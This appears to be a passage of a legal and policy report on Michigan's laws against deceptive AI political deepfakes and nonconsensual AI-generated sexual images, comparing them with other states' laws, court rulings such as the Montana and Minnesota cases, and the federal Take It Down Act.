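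The law may have helped, but the evidence is thin. Campaigns had other reasons to choose satire, which is funny and spreads well online. Texas also has a deepfake law, and its Republican nominee for the US Senate, Ken Paxton, still ran a highly realistic advertisement that mixed real and inaccurate statements from his opponent, according to *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026). Testing Bierlein's claim would require comparing how often realistic fakes appear in states with and without such laws.

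### Whether labels work

Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, doubts that AI-specific laws make much difference. He told Jackson that research shows voters typically don't notice disclaimers in advertisements, and that political advertisements rarely change minds about candidates. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, adds that fake advertisements can work even on viewers who know they are fake.

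Michigan's rules on format partly address Brennen's concern, because a disclaimer that is read aloud or stays on screen throughout is harder to miss than small print. No format can address O'Connor's concern. But if an advertisement still works on people who know it is fake, the problem is no longer deception, which was the basis of Tsernoglou's case for the laws.

If voters get used to seeing labels on AI material, they may also become more likely to trust a fake without one. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen worries that once fakes are common, people caught on a genuine recording will say it is fake. She calls Michigan's law "really strong" compared with other states', though she is not a neutral judge because her group helped write it.

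Brennen would prefer rules that apply regardless of the tool used. He argues that if deception is the problem, it shouldn't matter whether someone used AI, Photoshop or an actor. The Brink advertisement is a good example.

One reply is that AI forgery is so much faster and cheaper that it deserves its own rule. Brennen himself says speed and scale are part of what is new. A broader rule may also be harder to defend in court. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for a group that had challenged a separate Minnesota law against election disinformation, as Cox (2026) reported in *Appeals Court gives Minnesota group leeway to discourage voting by nonincarcerated felons*.

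### How other states' laws compare

By October 2026, about 31 states regulated political deepfakes and at least 28 required some disclosure of AI-generated content, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in Walker. Public Citizen also counted 31 states in July, according to Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test*.

Michigan's deepfake ban is narrower than several of the others, mainly because of how much a prosecutor has to prove about the distributor's state of mind:

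| State | When it applies | State of mind | Labelled fakes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 90 days before an election | Knows it is false; intends to harm a candidate and deceive voters | Lawful | Jail or fine; permanent injunction |
| Minnesota | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or once absentee voting starts | Knows or should know it is fake; intends to injure a candidate or influence the result | No exception in the text | Jail or fine; loss of office; injunction |
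| Texas | 30 days before an election | Intends to influence the result | Banned | Criminal prosecution |
| Montana | 60 days before an election | Intends to injure a candidate's or party's reputation, or to deceive voters | Lawful | Civil fines; up to two years in prison |

The table uses the 2023 wording of Minnesota's standard. FindLaw describes the current test as reckless disregard, which is harder to prove. The Montana prison term comes from a complaint against the law, quoted in Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*.

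California went further than any of these. One law banned materially deceptive media of candidates for 120 days before an election, and another would have made social media platforms remove deepfakes that users reported. California also has a plain labelling rule for political committees that resembles Michigan's disclosure law, described in WashU Law's *Political Media*. Michigan's rule is broader because it applies to anyone who buys an advertisement.

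A dispute in Texas shows why the length of the window matters. In September 2026 Vikki Goodwin, a Democrat, filed a criminal complaint against the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, over AI advertisements that showed her at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". She argued that Texas's 30-day window should be counted back from the start of early voting. Patrick's campaign called the video "obvious parody" and later removed the advertisements. Michigan's 90-day window would have covered the advertisements, so the dispute there would have been about whether anyone could believe the shirt was real.

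### What the courts have ruled

The most important ruling for Michigan came from Montana on 16 September 2026. A political committee called Accountability in State Government had sent out mailers with photographs of three candidates, edited to add pride flags and buttons with preferred pronouns. The candidates complained under the state's new deepfake law, and the committee sued. The state's campaign regulator then decided that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026).

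Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee anyway. According to the summary in AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she found that the law restricts speech based on its content and viewpoint. Such a law has to pass "strict scrutiny", which means the state must have a compelling reason for it and restrict no more speech than necessary. She accepted that protecting elections is a compelling reason but found the law too broad. Her order is a preliminary injunction that protects only the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel.

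The sponsor of Montana's law had argued that it only required disclosure and didn't prohibit anything. Tsernoglou's ban has the same basic design, so the ruling suggests that allowing labelled fakes may not be enough to make it constitutional. But Michigan has a better argument that its ban is narrow. The ban applies only to someone who knows the media is false and intends both to injure a candidate's reputation and to deceive voters. Under Montana's law, either intent is enough, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026).

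The finding about viewpoint is more worrying for Michigan, whose ban also covers fakes that attack a candidate but not fakes that praise one, as the Hudson case showed. A challenger could argue that this favours one side of a political argument. Montana's ruling does not bind Michigan judges, but a challenger could use its reasoning.

Minnesota's law has survived so far, but no court has ruled that it is constitutional. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, and Mary Franson, a state legislator, challenged it over an AI video of Kamala Harris. In February, a federal appeals court held in *Kohls v. Ellison* (Colloton, 2026) that Kohls could not sue because he labels his videos as parody, and a reasonable person would not mistake a labelled parody for the real thing. Franson, who had voted for the law, could sue because she had shared the video without a label, but the court refused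 her a preliminary injunction because she had waited 16 months.

The Harris video shows how easily a lawful fake can become an unlawful one. Kohls's label disappeared when Elon Musk shared the video, and there was evidence that a governor and a US senator thought it looked realistic. In Michigan, someone like Franson would probably be safe unless she meant to deceive people. Her case suggests that anyone who now asked for an urgent order against Michigan's laws would have to explain why they had waited since 2024.

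The Minnesota case is on hold while the court considers coordinating it with a similar suit by X, Musk's social media company, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page kept by the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. In California, courts have blocked much of the 120-day ban on free-speech grounds, according to MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026). They also struck down the state's requirements for platforms in August 2025, but that ruling matters less to Michigan, whose laws don't require platforms to remove anything. Courts have also blocked Hawaii's law, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*.

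Elias Law Group described Michigan's disclosure law as the first state law to regulate AI in political advertising whether or not its use could mislead anyone. A judge might see the required label as a small burden, like the usual line about who paid for an advertisement. But a judge who wanted the state to restrict no more speech than necessary could object to requiring a label on an image that misleads no one, such as an imaginary skyline.

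### The federal government

As of October 2026, Congress had set no federal standard for political deepfakes that would replace the states' rules. The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws through an executive order issued in December 2025. The order directed federal agencies to set up a task force to challenge state laws that it considers "onerous" to AI development, and to withhold funding from states that regulate AI, according to Alston & Bird (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court. Michigan's election laws seem an unlikely first target, since they regulate the people who distribute political messages and impose no requirements on the companies that build AI.

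## The laws on AI-generated sexual images

Michigan's Protection from Intimate Deep Fakes Act took effect on 26 August 2025. It covers realistic fakes that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or show the person in a sexual act. Anyone who creates or shares one commits a crime if they knew, or should have known, that it would cause harm. The person depicted can also sue.

### From political deepfakes to sexual ones

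Tsernoglou started on the first version of the legislation soon after sponsoring the 2023 election laws. In January 2024, before she introduced it, AI-generated pornographic pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread online and drew attention to the problem. Tsernoglou told the Michigan Advance reporter Valeski that political deepfakes and explicit images were "two of the most harmful misuses" of AI. She expected a general law on AI to be a "lengthy undertaking" and didn't want to wait for one.

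In March 2024 she introduced House Bill 5569, which contained the main provisions, and Bierlein sponsored its companion, House Bill 5570. Bridge Michigan reported that the House passed both on 12 June by 108 votes to 2, with Republicans Steve Carra and Neil Friske voting against. The bills died in the Senate during a turbulent session at the end of the year. According to Michigan Advance's *Michigan lawmakers*, Stephanie Chang, who chairs the Senate committee that later took them up, said the Senate had "every intention" of dealing with them.

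The two sponsors tried again on 30 January 2025. Republicans now controlled the House, and Bierlein took over the main bill as House Bill 4047. Tsernoglou sponsored House Bill 4048, which adds the new felony to the state's sentencing guidelines. The House passed both bills 104 to 1 on 24 April, and the Senate passed them 32 to 0 on 13 August, according to MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4047 / Public Act 11* (2025) and *2025 House Bill 4048 / Public Act 12* (2025). Governor Whitmer signed them on 26 August. In *Governor Whitmer Signs Bills to Protect Michiganders from Sexual Exploitation* (2025), from the Michigan Governor's Office, Tsernoglou called them the start of "a long, bumpy journey" towards regulating AI.

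### The evidence for a new law

Tsernoglou told Valeski that there "haven't been any regulations in place" against making explicit images of people without their consent. That was roughly true for fakes of adults, though a 2016 state law punished people who spread "revenge porn" to threaten, coerce or intimidate someone. The sponsors said that child pornography laws already covered fakes of minors. So one of the supporters' best-known examples is a poor illustration of the gap in the law. Public Citizen's *Michigan House Passes Bill Regulating Intimate A.I. Deepfakes* cited more than 30 teenage girls at a New Jersey high school whose classmates had passed around AI-made nudes of them.

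Supporters also argued that most victims are women. Home Security Heroes, a cybersecurity firm, found in 2023 that 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99% of the people targeted were women. But 94% of those in the pornographic videos worked in entertainment, while the sponsors stressed that the problem wasn't confined to celebrities. Both can be true, because a count of videos on the open internet would miss a picture sent around an office by text message. The most quoted figures are therefore of little use for understanding the people the sponsors most wanted to protect.

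The same firm counted 95,820 deepfake videos in 2023, 550% more than in 2019, Bridge Michigan reported. Tsernoglou told Michigan Public that AI was growing at an "exponential rate". Two counts four years apart aren't enough to tell whether growth is exponential, but the rise from about 15,000 videos is fast enough to support her argument.

News reports of the legislative hearings quote advocates and politicians describing what happened to victims, but not the victims themselves. Zoey Brewer of the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network told a House committee in March 2025 that victims dread every phone notification and stop going to work or class, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan lawmakers consider bills to ban deepfake pornography*. At a Senate hearing that June, Senator Paul Wojno said someone had sent his daughter's friend a fake image of herself and threatened to post it unless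 she paid. Bierlein had heard from families in his district. These accounts make the harm believable, though nobody estimated how often it happens in Michigan.

### What the act forbids

The Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 11* (2025) defines a "deep fake" as a recording or image so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it depicts an individual's speech or conduct. Its production must depend substantially on technical means rather than an impersonator. The act doesn't mention AI, so it covers a convincing composite made by hand in Photoshop, which the 2023 deepfake ban does not.

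The law covers a fake only if it shows genitals, an anus, a female nipple or a sexual act, defined as penetration or the intentional touching of intimate parts. It does not cover a fake picture of someone in underwear. It also does not cover a fake kiss, so it would not have helped Jason Tunney. The victim must also be identifiable, either from the fake itself or from personal information displayed with it, such as a name, school or social media account.

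Creating the fake is enough to break the law, even if no one shares it. "Dissemination" means distributing it to at least one person other than the victim. In a case like the one Wojno described, sending a woman a fake of herself isn't dissemination, but whoever made it can still be guilty of creating it.

A prosecutor must show that the defendant knew or reasonably should have known that creating or spreading the fake would cause physical, emotional, reputational or economic harm. The wording allows two readings when someone makes an image but keeps it on his own computer. The defendant could argue that a picture nobody else sees harms nobody. The prosecutor could reply that the act lists creation and distribution as alternatives, so it is enough that distribution would foreseeably cause harm.

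The sponsors' original text applied only to people who knew the fake would do harm or showed "reckless disregard" for whether it would, according to the House Fiscal Agency's *Protection from Intimate Deep Fakes Act* (2025). The House replaced recklessness with "reasonably should have known", which also covers people who never thought about the harm. In 2023 the House had narrowed the election deepfake ban by replacing recklessness with actual knowledge.

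Consent is a defence only if the depicted person knowingly and voluntarily signed a plain-language written agreement that includes a general description of the fake.

### Penalties and lawsuits

The basic offence is a misdemeanour, with up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $3,000, or both. It becomes a felony, with up to three years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both, if any of the following applies:

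- The victim suffers a financial loss because of the fake.
- The offender intends to profit from spreading it.
- The offender runs a website, app or online service for the purpose of creating or spreading it.
- The offender posts it on a website.
- The offender intends to harass, extort, threaten or harm the victim.
- The offender has a previous conviction for the same crime.

Even a first offender commits a felony by posting a fake on a website, though Bridge Michigan described the felony as a penalty for repeat offenders when it reported on the Senate vote. The misdemeanour mostly applies to people who make a fake or share it privately without meaning any harm. The act doesn't define "website", so a defendant who posted only in a phone app's group chat might contest the felony charge.

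In a civil suit, the victim can recover financial losses, compensation for anguish and humiliation, any profit the defendant made, and legal costs including reasonable attorney fees. She can file confidentially and ask the court to let her use a pseudonym. The court can issue a temporary restraining order during the case, and a defendant who violates an order can owe her up to $1,000 a day. The sponsors had also proposed a civil fine of up to $100,000, payable to the victim, but the House removed it before the April vote, as the Michigan House of Representatives' *Substitute for House Bill No. 4047* (2025) shows.

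### An example with two students

Suppose Daniel, 19, uses an AI app to turn a photograph of Priya, a 19-year-old classmate, into a realistic nude. If he does this to humiliate her, he commits a felony even if nobody else sees the picture, because he intends to cause her emotional harm. If he is only curious and keeps the picture to himself, the charge would be a misdemeanour at most, and he could argue that he had no reason to expect any harm.

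He then texts the picture to a friend as a joke. That is dissemination, and he should have known that it could hurt her. A week later he posts it on a public web forum with the caption "AI, not real". The post is a felony whatever his motive, and the caption is no defence. Priya once laughed and told him to go ahead, but that would not help him because she signed nothing.

Priya can sue Daniel in the county where she lives and ask the court to order him to take the picture down. If she loses a job over it, she can claim the lost pay. She can't use the act to sue the forum for hosting the picture. If she were 16, prosecutors could also use the older laws on child sexual abuse material, because the act leaves other laws in place.

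### Why a label doesn't help

Tsernoglou's election laws are based on the assumption that a fake stops doing harm once the audience knows it is fake. That is plausible when the harm is a voter's mistaken belief about a candidate. But the picture of Priya humiliates her even if everyone on the forum reads the caption saying it is fake, so a law meant to protect her has to ban the picture itself.

Daniel's lawyer might still argue that the "not real" label takes the image outside the act's definition of a deep fake, but the argument would probably fail. A deep fake must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it, and the lawyer could say that a reasonable person who reads the label wouldn't. A federal appeals court reasoned in much this way about labelled parody in the Minnesota election case. But one of the act's defences to a civil suit, for fakes about a matter of public interest,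 requires the defendant to have clearly identified the item as a deep fake. That defence would be pointless if a label already took the item outside the definition.

The public-interest defence also requires a lawful public purpose and a good-faith effort to prevent further spread. The criminal part of the act has a looser exemption, which requires only a matter of public interest and a lawful public purpose, not a label. Other exemptions cover police investigations, reports of unlawful conduct, medical treatment and court proceedings.

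### The objections

According to Michigan Public's *Deep fake sexual images bills pass Michigan House* (2024), Carra agreed that deepfakes were a problem but objected to the heavy fines and the rule on consent. By April 2025 the $100,000 fine had been removed, but he still cast the only vote against the legislation. That day he proposed an amendment that would have made any consent a defence, including spoken consent, but the House rejected it.

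He had a point about couples who make such images together and never think of signing a contract. The requirement of foreseeable harm gives them some protection, since a willing partner may not be harmed, but less if the relationship ends and one of them says she never agreed. The argument for requiring written consent is that a defendant could otherwise claim spoken consent in nearly every case, and the victim would have to disprove that claim.

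The broader free-speech objection came from outside the legislature. Bridge Michigan cited a 2021 paper from the Regulatory Transparency Project, part of the Federalist Society, a group of conservative and libertarian lawyers. The paper argued that banning deepfakes could stifle satire. Michigan's act has no exemption for satire, so the maker of a realistic nude that mocked a governor would have to rely on the exemption for matters of public interest. The sponsors answered mainly by pointing to the damage deepfakes do. Bierlein said in 2024 that fakes could ruin a person's reputation, marriage and working life, and told the House in 2025 that they were "not harmless pranks", as quoted in MIRS's *AI, Deepfake Porn Banned Under House-Passed Bills* (2025). Such damage gives the state a strong interest in acting, even if the act might also catch some satire. It would probably not catch much,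 since political satire rarely needs realistic nudity.

Shobita Parthasarathy, who directs a science and technology policy programme at the University of Michigan, thought the 2024 bills required too little of technology companies. She told Valeski that lawsuits are emotionally and financially hard on victims, and that AI companies should have to watermark their output or limit what users can generate. She still preferred the bills to no protection. The criminal penalties and attorney fee awards take some of the burden off victims, but neither requires companies to prevent people from making these images.

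### The Senate's shield for AI developers

The final text requires even less of companies. The Senate replaced the House's text with a substitute that made one substantive change, exempting the developers and providers of technology used to make a deepfake, provided that the technology is not designed, marketed or deployed for making nonconsensual sexual fakes and that their terms of service prohibit explicit deepfakes. The House's text already gave immunity to websites that host the material, though Bridge Michigan described that immunity as the Senate's change.

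The exemption doesn't protect an app that advertises its ability to undress people in photographs, but it does protect a general image generator, even if its filters work badly, because the act requires a written rule without requiring the company to enforce it. Without the exemption, a victim could at least have argued that a company whose tool produced the image had helped to create it.

When the bill returned to the House on 19 August, Jason Morgan, a Democrat and co-sponsor, moved to remove the exemption, but the motion failed. The House then accepted the Senate's version by 97 to 5. The Michigan *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025) lists Carra and the Democrats Laurie Pohutsky, Helena Scott, Dylan Wegela and Veronica Paiz as voting against it. All four Democrats had voted for the bill in April, and all but Wegela were co-sponsors. The journal gives no reasons, but the exemption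 is the most likely one because little else had changed. Tsernoglou and Morgan voted for the bill.

### The federal law and the first cases

President Trump signed the federal Take It Down Act in May 2025, three months before Michigan's act became law. The federal act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. The lawyers Lindsey Mead and Alexander Rusek compare the two laws in the Ingham County Bar Association's *Briefs*. The federal maximum for publishing an image of an adult is two years in prison, less than the maximum for Michigan's felony, and the federal act doesn't cover creating a fake without publishing it. But it does punish threats to publish, with up to 18 months in prison when the target is an adult.

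Its most useful addition for victims is that, since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't. Priya could send the forum such a request without going to court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups had warned the US Senate that the rule would also lead platforms to remove lawful speech. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against the abuse of intimate images, wanted such images removed quickly but called the provision unconstitutionally vague and open to misuse.

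In April 2026 an Ohio man pleaded guilty in what prosecutors believe was the first conviction under the federal act, according to the ABA Journal's *Man who generated sexually explicit deepfakes may be first convicted*. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reported that he had used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models. The next month, federal prosecutors charged two men over AI nudes of female celebrities, according to Offenhartz's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026).

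In March 2026, the State of Michigan's *Legal Update No. 168* (2026) gave police guidance on the state's new crimes. Prosecutors used other laws in two Michigan cases that year. In January, a Commerce Township man pleaded guilty to federal cyberstalking after making AI nudes of a social media influencer, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan's *Commerce Township man pleads guilty to using AI-generated pornography*. He had made them in February and March 2025, before either the state or the federal act existed. In Presque Isle County, a court sentenced a man for aggravated possession of child sexually abusive material and for using computers to commit a crime. The Alpena News' *Presque Isle CSAM case highlights increasing prevalence of AI pornography* (2026) presented the case as a sign that AI-generated pornography is becoming more common in criminal cases.
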